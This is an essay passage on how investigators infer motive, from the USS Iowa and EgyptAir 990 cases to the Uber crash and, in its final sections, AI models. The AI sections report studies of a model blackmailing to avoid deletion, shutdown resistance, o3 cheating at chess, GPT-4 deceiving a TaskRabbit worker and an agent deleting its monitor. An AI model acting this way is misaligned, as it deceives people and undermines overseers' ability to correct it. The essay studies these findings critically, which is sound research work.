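The House committee had also asked for outside opinions on the FBI's analysis. *APA's Expert Panel in the Congressional Review of the USS Iowa Incident* (Poythress, Otto and colleagues, 1993) describes how the American Psychological Association organised a review by 12 psychologists. Two psychiatrists also took part. *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel* (Otto, Poythress and colleagues, 1993) compared all 14 experts' reports. Eleven criticised the conclusions of the Navy and the FBI, but the experts' own judgements varied considerably and they agreed only on broad categories. They had far more material than investigators usually get for such an assessment, and all of them still wanted more.

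Agreement of this kind is called reliability. It doesn't guarantee validity, or getting the right answer, because experts can agree and all be wrong. But if they contradict each other about the same man, at least one of them must be wrong.

Studies of psychological autopsies find much better agreement when the question is narrower. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* (Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues, 2013) summarises several, including one in which Kelly and Mann compared psychiatric diagnoses made by psychological autopsy with those clinicians had given the same 131 people while they were alive. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two sets of judgements agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.84 for the main psychiatric disorders and 0.65 for personality disorders. These are good results, though they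 measure agreement about diagnoses rather than motives.

Zhang, Wang and Fang (2018), in *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*, tested what relatives and friends know by studying people who could still answer for themselves. They interviewed 416 people in rural China about recent events in their lives, then asked two informants about each person. The first was usually a close relative and the second a friend, colleague or neighbour. The table shows how often the informants reported a certain kind of event when the person had reported one.

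| Kind of event | First informant | Either informant |
|---|---|---|
| Family life | 63% | 73% |
| Marriage | 55% | 62% |
| Health | 49% | 62% |
| Work and study | 26% | 45% |
| Legal and other | 14% | 22% |

The researchers concluded that informants often miss events but seldom invent them. This slightly overstates the accuracy of the combined reports, because when a person reported no event of a given kind, at least one informant still reported one in about 9 to 20% of cases. These informants also had no death to explain, unlike the people investigators normally interview.

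Informants seem to be weakest on relationships, which often matter for motive. The supposed motive in the Iowa case, for example, was a broken friendship. In *Studying suicide using proxy-based data*, also from rural China, researchers asked living people to rate their own quality of life and asked informants to rate it too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the informants' combined answers and the people's own was 0.62 for physical health but 0.32 for family relationships.

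The quality of this research varies, so Conner, Chapman and colleagues developed a 16-item checklist for assessing it, which they present in *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*. The checklist covers how well a study reports its methods, whether its results apply to other people, how well it guards against bias, and whether it is large enough. Raters who used it on 26 studies agreed on 86.5% of their judgements (kappa 0.71). But studies that did well on some items often did badly on others. The items' internal consistency was 0.56, and researchers usually want at least 0.7, so a total score may not mean much. The checklist also does not assess whether an investigator has understood a particular death.

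A more direct test would use deaths whose explanation is already known. Canter describes a proposal to give experts a case file without the decisive item, such as a suicide note, and see whether they still reach the correct verdict. He wrote in 2000 that nobody seemed to have done this. One of the FBI agents in the Iowa case thought trying to validate the method was "an exercise in futility".

Such opinions can still influence officials. In a 1986 experiment by Jobes and colleagues, which Canter also describes, 95 medical examiners read reports containing only physical and circumstantial evidence, while 100 others read the same reports with a psychological opinion added. The two groups reached distinctly different judgements about the deaths.

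### Tests of criminal profilers

Researchers have done more to test criminal profilers, who infer what an unknown offender is like from the crime. Profiling differs from reconstructing a known person's motive, but it relies on similar reasoning, and the police learn the correct answers in solved cases.

Pinizzotto and Finkel (1990), in *Criminal Personality Profiling*, gave files from a solved rape and a solved murder to 28 people, including profilers, detectives, clinical psychologists and students. The profilers were more accurate than the others about the rapist but not about the murderer. Kocsis and colleagues (2000) also used a solved murder, comparing five profilers with police officers, psychologists, students and self-declared psychics. The profilers did somewhat better overall. Snook and colleagues (2007) pooled such experiments in *Taking Stock of Criminal Profiling* and found that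 profilers and experienced investigators together were only marginally better than other people at predicting offenders' overall characteristics. Self-described profilers had a clearer advantage when counted separately. Profilers may therefore have some skill, but the samples are tiny, and experience investigating violent crime does not seem to provide much of that skill on its own.

Profiles can also seem more accurate than they are. Alison, Smith and Morgan (2003) gave two groups of police officers the same real profile, one with a description of the real offender and the other with a description of an invented, very different man. Both groups thought the profile fitted fairly well. The FBI's description of Hartwig as a "troubled young man" would similarly fit many sailors.

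### Knowing how the story ends

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been, given the facts in the account. He didn't tell one group how the war had ended. He told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

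People judge an outcome as more likely once they believe it happened, which is called hindsight bias. In one of Fischhoff's experiments, people who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it about 57%. The other outcomes also seemed likelier to people who believed they had happened, even though most of these people had been told a false outcome. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they could not.

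Something similar could easily have happened with Hartwig. The traits that seemed so revealing after the explosion would not have singled him out beforehand. His scrapbook on ship disasters would have seemed only a mildly odd hobby for a sailor if he had not died in one. When reporters asked whether the Navy would now screen its sailors more strictly, its second-ranking admiral said it saw no need for drastic changes, because Hartwig had looked like a bright, "clean-cut sailor" who did his job.

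People also tend to attribute others' behaviour to their character, even when the situation is enough to explain it. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris asked students to read an essay about Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion of him. Students who were told that the writer had been assigned a side still rated the writers of favourable essays at about 44 and the writers of hostile ones at about 23, on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for Castro).

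Character is sometimes the right explanation, since many co-pilots have been alone in a cockpit and hardly any have done what Lubitz did. But to use character as evidence, an investigator has to compare the suspect with other people in the same position. The suspect in the Iowa explosion read about weapons, exaggerated in letters home and talked about how he would like to die. These details are easier to turn into a story than the condition of a bag of powder, but if many other young gunners on the ship did the same, the details have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's mind.

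### What studies of groups can show

Defenders of the psychological autopsy can accept most of this and reply that the method is mainly useful for studying groups. Chachamovich and colleagues included all 120 suicides among Inuit in the Canadian territory of Nunavut from 2003 to 2006. They matched each person who died with a living person of the same sex, similar age and the same community, then interviewed relatives and friends of both. If informants in both groups forget similar amounts, their mistakes will make real differences harder to detect but are unlikely to create false ones. Studies with this case-control design have repeatedly linked suicide to depression, impulsiveness and childhood abuse.

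The reply is good, but the two groups of informants may make different mistakes. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* warns that people bereaved by suicide may remember the person who died as more impulsive or aggressive. The study's comparison group was people who had died of natural causes or in accidents, so that both groups of informants were bereaved. This should help, but the groups' memories may still differ because only one group has a suicide to explain.

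Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether a risk factor caused a particular suicide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 in 10,000 people with some risk factor kill themselves each year, compared with 1 in 10,000 otherwise similar people without it. If the factor causes the difference, it accounts for two out of every three suicides in the first group. A health service can use this finding to prevent deaths, but a coroner investigating one of those suicides cannot tell whether the factor caused it. Chachamovich and colleagues note that depression is the most common diagnosis among people who die by suicide, and that the vast majority of people with major depression never attempt it.

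### Working rules

The first rule to take from the Iowa case is that investigators should use evidence independent of the suspect's personality to establish that somebody acted deliberately before they ask why. BEA could do this for the Germanwings crash because it had the autopilot settings. The Navy had no comparable evidence, so it needed to keep treating an accident as possible.

Canter advises investigators to write down the rival explanations and the evidence each would require, which would have helped here. To test the explanation of an accidental overram, the Navy would have needed tests with real powder, which it could have run in the first few months. Canter also wants investigators to say how they checked each piece of evidence and how it led to their conclusion. Under that rule, the Navy could not have kept using the sailor's statement without disclosing that he had withdrawn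 it.

Investigators who ask an expert for an opinion should share all the evidence but not their own theory. If they can, they should ask several experts to work separately, and publish any disagreements between them. The experts should say how common the suspect's traits are among similar people who did no harm, and how often their method has been right in cases where the answer is known. If nobody has tested the method, they should say so.

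Finally, investigators need to be able to answer "undetermined" without it counting as a failure. Regulations required Milligan to identify the cause as far as possible, and according to *Proceedings*, the public would have harshly criticized the Navy for not naming someone. The Navy spent $25 million on its two investigations before saying it did not know the cause.

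## Why do accident investigators look beyond motive?

The Navy could have trained the USS Iowa's gun crews better and stopped them using unsuitable powder without knowing whether Clayton Hartwig had caused the explosion. Even a correct account of his motive would have explained the actions of only one man, who was already dead. Civil aviation has a rule that directs investigators to look for whatever could cause the next accident, rather than for a motive.

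### Prevention and blame

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out the purpose of a safety investigation in *Annex 13* (2024) to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. The sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and police can still apportion blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so separately.

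The rule exists partly because pilots and engineers tell investigators more if they don't expect a prosecutor to use what they say against them, and partly because finding a culprit tends to end the inquiry. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, a guide to incident reporting for chiropractors, points out that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, but it separates the act from its context and leaves the same conditions in place for the next person.

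The rule doesn't stop investigators from finding that someone acted on purpose, as BEA did after the Germanwings crash. But it is harder to uphold when people suspect a crime. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, criminal and judicial proceedings are the most common reason why final accident reports are late or never published. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 because some states had stopped safety investigations, or handed them to other bodies, after suspected deliberate acts. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, makes clear that safety investigators must get all the evidence without delay. If they don't, the police may establish who did it and why without anyone examining how one person was able to do it.

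### Reason, Dekker and Leveson

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as a checklist, an alarm or a check by a second person, and each has holes. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line staff, and others are latent failures, such as bad management decisions or flawed designs, which can go unnoticed for years. Harm gets through when the holes line up. Suppose three independent barriers each fail 1 time in 100. All three would fail together 1 time in a million, but a single budget cut that weakened all of them would make that much more likely.

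In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that what people did made sense to them at the time, given what they knew, what they were trying to do and where their attention was. He calls this the local rationality principle. If an act looks senseless, the investigator hasn't yet reconstructed the situation as the person saw it, without the hindsight that Fischhoff's experiments showed is hard to set aside. Dekker still asks about reasons, but he expects ordinary ones, like wanting to finish on time. An act can make sense to the person and still be negligent or cruel, so explaining it this way doesn't excuse it.

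Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a hierarchy in which lawmakers constrain regulators, regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operators, and operators control machines. Each level needs feedback from the one below. The investigator asks what each level was supposed to prevent, what it did, and why the people there thought that was enough. In this model, an accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because the parts may interact in a way nobody planned for.

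All three approaches share a weakness with the search for a motive. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions built into a model shape what the analysis finds. Almost every organisation has bad managers and skipped checks, just as many sailors have odd hobbies. An investigator who blames an accident on such faults should be able to explain why similar organisations with the same faults had no accident, or show that fixing the faults would have changed the outcome.

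### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An experimental automated system that Uber had fitted to the car, a Volvo, was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out what happened from the car's records. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

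| Seconds before impact | What the software classified the woman as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her but predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between "stationary" and "moving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
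| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Registered an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Every time the classification changed, the software deleted its record of where she had been, so it kept losing evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It assigned goals to other road users, for example by assuming that a bicycle in a traffic lane was travelling along that lane. But its designers had not programmed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

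Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The software was also not designed to use the hardest braking they allowed just to soften a collision that such braking could no longer prevent, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

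Investigators could explain the car's behaviour without attributing a motive to it. Engineers had chosen the rules that caused the car to lose track of the woman's path and hold back its brakes, and investigators could find out what those rules were.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

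She had also completed this route 73 times with the system driving. On her previous lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it gets more reliable. Dekker looks for this kind of explanation, which doesn't change the fact that she broke Uber's ban on phones.

An investigator who follows Leveson's questions moves from the operator to the company. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut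 the operators in each car from two to one because a new tablet made note-taking easier. Uber had no safety division, and although it had cameras pointed at the operators, supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

Each of these decisions had a sensible reason. But the delayed braking and the missing Volvo system both made the car depend more on an alert operator, and Uber had just removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. So the holes lined up because the decisions were connected, whereas in the simplest version of Reason's model holes line up by chance.

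Arizona required no safety review for test cars with a person inside. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety reports, but did not require or evaluate them.

The NTSB still named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, weak state oversight and the pedestrian's own actions as contributing factors. But it addressed its six recommendations to the federal agency, the state, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber, not to the operator. A county prosecutor, by contrast, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

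Uber later changed the software to keep a record of an object's path, removed the braking delay, turned Volvo's system back on and put a second operator in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed her. Uber ran this test itself and knew what the software had to avoid, but the test is still much better evidence about causes than anyone has for Hartwig's motive.

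### EgyptAir 990

EgyptAir Flight 990 was flying from New York to Cairo on 31 October 1999 when it dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to investigate under Annex 13 because the aircraft was Egyptian and crashed in international waters, but it asked the NTSB to investigate instead.

According to the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), the relief co-pilot asked to take the controls 20 minutes into the flight, although he would normally have taken over after three or four hours. The captain then went to the toilet. Alone in the cockpit, the relief co-pilot quietly said "I rely on God", a phrase he said eleven times in all. About a minute later he disconnected the autopilot, then cut the engines to idle and pushed the nose down.

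The captain got back about 12 seconds into the dive and kept asking what was happening. He pulled back on his controls while the relief first officer kept pushing forward, and the two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, moved in opposite directions. The relief first officer shut off fuel to the engines, and the captain said "Pull with me" several times.

The NTSB examined four possible mechanical failures in depth. None matched the airplane's recorded movements, and pilots who tried them in a simulator consistently recovered. The relief first officer had also shown no surprise and made no attempt to pull up. The board concluded that his control inputs caused the crash, but that "the reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." It reached no conclusion about his intent, whereas the BEA later concluded that the Germanwings co-pilot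 had acted deliberately.

Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this. In its reply to a 2001 draft, which the NTSB attached to its report, it accused the board of deciding on suicide within days, based on leaks and a bad translation. Investigators had first taken the Arabic phrase to mean "I place my fate in the hands of God", and Egyptian officials explained that people say it before everyday tasks. Their objection was reasonable, because a phrase that many pilots might say before ordinary work is weak evidence of suicide. But it is harder to explain why someone would keep saying it calmly in a dive and never call for help.

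The Egyptian team thought two of the actuators that move the elevator had failed. David Learmount, an aviation journalist, wrote that the two sides agreed only on the aircraft's flight path. The NTSB's case is stronger, because a theory of mechanical failure has to fit the elevator data and also explain why an experienced instructor did nothing about the failure.

Egypt also complained that the board had shown no motive. This objection is weak because the evidence about the controls, if it is good enough, doesn't need a motive to support it. Investigators found no clear motive for Stephen Paddock either, but there is no serious doubt that he fired the shots.

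The Egyptians' insistence on looking at the machinery may still have made flying safer. By their account, their recommendations led the US aviation regulator to issue two orders to inspect the Boeing 767's elevator system. Rivets in that system had sheared on other aircraft, so they needed checking whether or not they had anything to do with Flight 990.

### When someone means harm

Reason's model fits the Egyptian crash less well than the one in Tempe. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes, the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Three barriers that fail together one time in a million are good protection against bad luck, but someone who wants to cause harm can wait until all three are open. If the relief first officer acted deliberately, he only had to wait for the captain to leave. The Boeing's controls also let each pilot move one half of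 the elevator if the two sides conflict, which helps when one side jams but not much when one pilot is trying to crash.

The main objection to fixing circumstances is that a determined person will find another way. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that terrorists took more hostages elsewhere. A fix can even help a later attacker. Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to stop hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain before crashing the plane in 2015.

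Often, though, making harm more difficult in one way or place doesn't shift it to another. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) studied suicides as Britain's household gas became less poisonous. In 1963, gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. By 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared, and the yearly total for all methods had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693, so most people who would have used gas did not turn to another method. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects that changed the setting, for example with better lighting or locks. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the comparisons, while in 27% it also fell in places or at times that the project didn't cover.

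These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from people in a temporary crisis and from offenders looking for an easy chance. They apply less to someone who has planned for months and will accept a lot of trouble to succeed. Whether harm moves elsewhere depends on what the person wants and what else would satisfy it, so an investigator who needs to predict this still has to ask about motive.

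*In Defence of the Human Factor* recommends Reason's approach for computer security, where there is an actual attacker. It argues that firing the employee whose mistake let the attacker in doesn't fix the patchy systems that made the mistake so damaging. This is right about the employee, but it doesn't help a company predict whether the attacker will return.

Reason used a test that helps investigators decide which kind of explanation to look for. They ask whether another person with similar training would probably have done the same in that position. In Tempe, many operators might have. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash, even though it hardly ever checked, so replacing one operator would have left most of the danger in place. On Flight 990, almost any other pilot would have flown on to Cairo, so the explanation had to involve something particular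 to that pilot. His reasons would be worth knowing, especially if they could help an airline recognise another pilot in the same state.

An airline can act before anyone knows the motive. It can require a second person in the cockpit whenever a pilot leaves, which European regulators recommended after Germanwings and later relaxed. This would not stop everyone, since on Flight 990 the captain came back but could not save the aircraft. But the rule is cheap, and it works the same way whether a pilot is ill, angry or unconscious.

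Knowing the motive matters more when the actor will act again. A dead pilot can't adapt to a new rule, but a company may run the same AI model in thousands of places at once, and a fix in one place leaves the model's tendency unchanged in all the others. Developers can also put a different model in exactly the same situation, a test that Reason could only imagine.

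## Does it make sense to look for a motive in a machine?

The NTSB could explain the Uber car's behaviour without citing a motive because engineers had written the rules it followed. A language model has no such rules for investigators to look up, so they tend to explain its behaviour as they would a person's, by what it wanted and believed. Some researchers think this is often the best explanation available, while others think it repeats the old mistake of attributing human motives to animals.

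### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one works out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that the machine works as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and then works out the most rational move. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for the first two methods to be practical, so a human player did best by treating the machine like an intelligent opponent. Dennett thought it didn't matter whether people called the computer's information "beliefs", because the predictions were the same.

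Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) argues that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really does have beliefs. An obvious worry is that this strategy works on everything. We could explain why a lectern never moves, for example, by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the desire to fit, so the desire doesn't help us predict anything new.

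An investigator can test any proposed motive by checking whether it predicts anything beyond the act it explains. "The agent deleted the monitor because it wanted the monitor gone" fails this test because it only restates the act. If the proposed motive is that the agent wanted the program to run faster, it passes, since it predicts that the agent will also remove other slow modules and will leave a fast monitor alone. Dennett's strategy starts by assuming that the agent is rational, which excludes an agent that always acts against its own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer needs this kind of assumption to infer an agent's wants from its behaviour.

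Dennett pointed out that only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, so looking for the goal behind a harmful act will mislead investigators if the act was a malfunction. This weakness in the strategy matters because investigators mostly get cases in which something has gone wrong. Some philosophers also want more than successful prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

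### Motives as patterns

Dennett still had to explain why a motive is more than a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he used pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in which a program had printed black bars and then added random errors. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one. The bars can therefore be real even though some dots break the pattern, but with enough errors, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description is no shorter.

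*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motive as a simple explanatory factor, deliberately borrowing from the intentional stance. On this view, a motive is a short description of what a model does over many runs.

The experiment with the investors' email shows the limits of such a description. Aditya and Gerson changed the email's recipient but kept its content the same. Kimi K2.5 disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 29% when it was going to a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. So "it wanted to warn people with money at stake" is a better summary than "it wanted to expose wrongdoing". But a concern for investors' money does not explain why removing the ethical content had such a large effect. The best description needs at least two motives, and each motive that investigators add makes it less simple.

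The essay's definition is also too loose, because some simple factors are not motives. The essay describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone. The prompt told the model to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing this instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction explains a lot of the behaviour, but it isn't something the model wanted. To count as a motive, a factor has to concern what the act would achieve.

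### Split beliefs and borrowed characters

The essay gives three reasons to doubt that models have coherent motives, and credits most of this discussion to the researcher Jack Lindsey. One is that a model may have a belief at one point in a text and lack it at the next. For example, an agent's activations might represent a file as a monitor while it reads the file, but as leftover test code when it writes the delete command. It would then be unclear whether the agent knew it was deleting a monitor.

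People also contradict themselves, and Dennett held that when they deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. An investigator can narrow the question to what the model represented when it issued the command. Even then, whether the command was misalignment or a mistake depends on what the model knew, and in some cases that question may have no answer.

In a model, one internal process may drive an act while a different one represents disapproval of it. This makes it harder to say that the model knowingly did wrong. We assume that a person's disapproval could at least have affected the decision, but in a model, the process that represents disapproval might have no influence on the one that drives the act. The model could still have a motive, since people also have motives for doing things they disapprove of, as many smokers do.

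The third reason is that a model's act can reflect a character other than the assistant it was trained to play. Before developers trained it to write as a helpful assistant, the model learned to continue text by and about all sorts of people. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. Someone who had tested the model without mentioning a date could have described its motives correctly and still been badly wrong about how it would act when told it was 1984.

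With an AI system, it is not obvious which entity would have the motive. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity, terms that leave open whether it has real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that somebody eventually has to settle that question.

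An investigator who wants to prevent the next incident doesn't need to settle whether the model really had a motive, though a court that wanted to blame the model would. If Chalmers is right that a new conversation involves a different entity, a rerun doesn't test the one that deleted the monitor. The rerun is still useful, because the company mainly needs to know how often other conversations with the same model would go the same way.

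### The comparison with ape language

In AI research, scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers who report scheming are repeating the errors of people who tried to teach apes to talk. The critics work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so it is hard to accuse them of not caring about the risk.

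In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim seemed to keep signing until he got what he wanted. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for ape language research collapsed.

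Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a well-known story from the GPT-4 report, the model pretended to be blind so that a worker from the website TaskRabbit would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain about missing controls and loose definitions. In a study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which they accept was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though bad players make unexpected moves too.

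The story around an experiment can make a model's response to conflicting instructions look more sinister than it is. Researchers sometimes tell a model both to finish a set of maths problems and to let itself be shut down, then report its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if it had to recommend one dessert but learned that another was better, and nobody would find that frightening. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a shutdown case of this kind, and according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the behaviour disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

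Summerfield and colleagues object to words like "pretending", which they counted 137 times in one paper. They argue that models can play many roles, and that playing one convincingly does not show how a model behaves otherwise, just as an actor's convincing performance as a gangster does not show how he behaves offstage.

A single anecdote can refute the claim that a model *never* blackmails anyone, however contrived the situation, but it can't show how common the behaviour is or what causes it. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player calling a good serve out, since one bad call doesn't tell us whether the player cheated or made a mistake.

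The comparison with actors also supports looking for motives in a model. A gangster in a play has motives, and the audience needs to understand them to follow the plot. If a company uses a model as an assistant, the assistant's motives matter to customers for as long as the model stays in character. Researchers also need mental terms to study deception, because deceiving people means getting them to believe something the deceiver doesn't. Summerfield and colleagues accept such terms if researchers can show that the model kept an accurate picture of the facts while it misled someone.

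Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* notes that scientists long refused to explain animal behaviour by beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared treating animals like people. They later found complex thinking in primates, crows, octopuses and honey bees. Terrace's remedy of recording everything and testing duller explanations protects against both mistakes.

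Some AI researchers now look for motives by adjusting a scenario and checking whether the AI's behaviour changes. Järviniemi and colleagues found that threats to the AI and conflicts between its goals and those of humans made unsanctioned behaviour more common, which is some evidence that the behaviour was goal-directed.

### Wrong goals or no goals

Hägele and colleagues reached a rather different picture by asking how consistent models' failures are. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

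error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. The team calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested four 2025 models or model families (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3) on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

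Larger models were not reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for reaching a known goal. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to keep aiming at it. The researchers expect that future AI failures will often look like industrial accidents and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

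RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. A calculation shows why this matters for motives. Suppose a run scores 1 if the agent leaves the monitor alone and 0 if the agent deletes it, and p is the share of runs that score 1. The average squared error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p.

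| What the agent does (invented cases) | p | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately sabotages the monitor in 1 run out of 100 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Deliberately sabotages it in 90 runs out of 100 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Mistakes it for leftover test code every time | 0 | 0% |

The incoherence measure captures how consistent outcomes are, not whether there was a goal behind them. It would rate a careful saboteur that rarely acts as almost entirely incoherent and an agent that is always confused as perfectly coherent. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent failures can have at least three different mechanisms, each needing its own fix, so an investigator who finds incoherence still has to explain it.

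Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had aimed at roughly what the developers wanted. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve. In many of the cases that concern investigators, training did reward the wrong thing.

Their result is still a useful warning against building a theory on one strange transcript. If the model would have acted differently in the next run, chance may explain much of what it did. To find out whether a goal was also involved, investigators should look at what changes the rate of the behaviour. Random errors should not become more common when misbehaviour would bring a benefit, unless those situations are also more confusing. Kimi K2.5's disclosures were far from certain in most versions of the email task, but their rate rose and fell with the recipient's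 financial stake. Inconsistent behaviour can still have a motive, as it often does in people. In a survey that Hägele and colleagues report, the humans, organisations, animals and AI models that some raters considered more intelligent were the ones that other raters considered less coherent.

### What investigators can do with a model

Investigators of a dead person's motives would envy some of the evidence that a model can provide.

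| | A person who has died | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the situation | Impossible | Possible if someone saved the transcript and files, though outside services may have changed |
| Changing one thing | Only by comparing different people | Edit an instruction, a file or an earlier message and run it again |
| Looking inside | An autopsy, which doesn't show thoughts | Recompute the activations, given access to the model's numbers |
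| Record of reasoning | Sometimes a note, letter or diary | Often a chain of thought |
| Past | Relatives, doctors, employers, school records | Training data, training records and earlier transcripts, but no life outside them |
| Number of actors | Usually one | Many instances at once, each with its own instructions and history |
| Reaction to the inquiry | None | May behave differently if it recognises a test |

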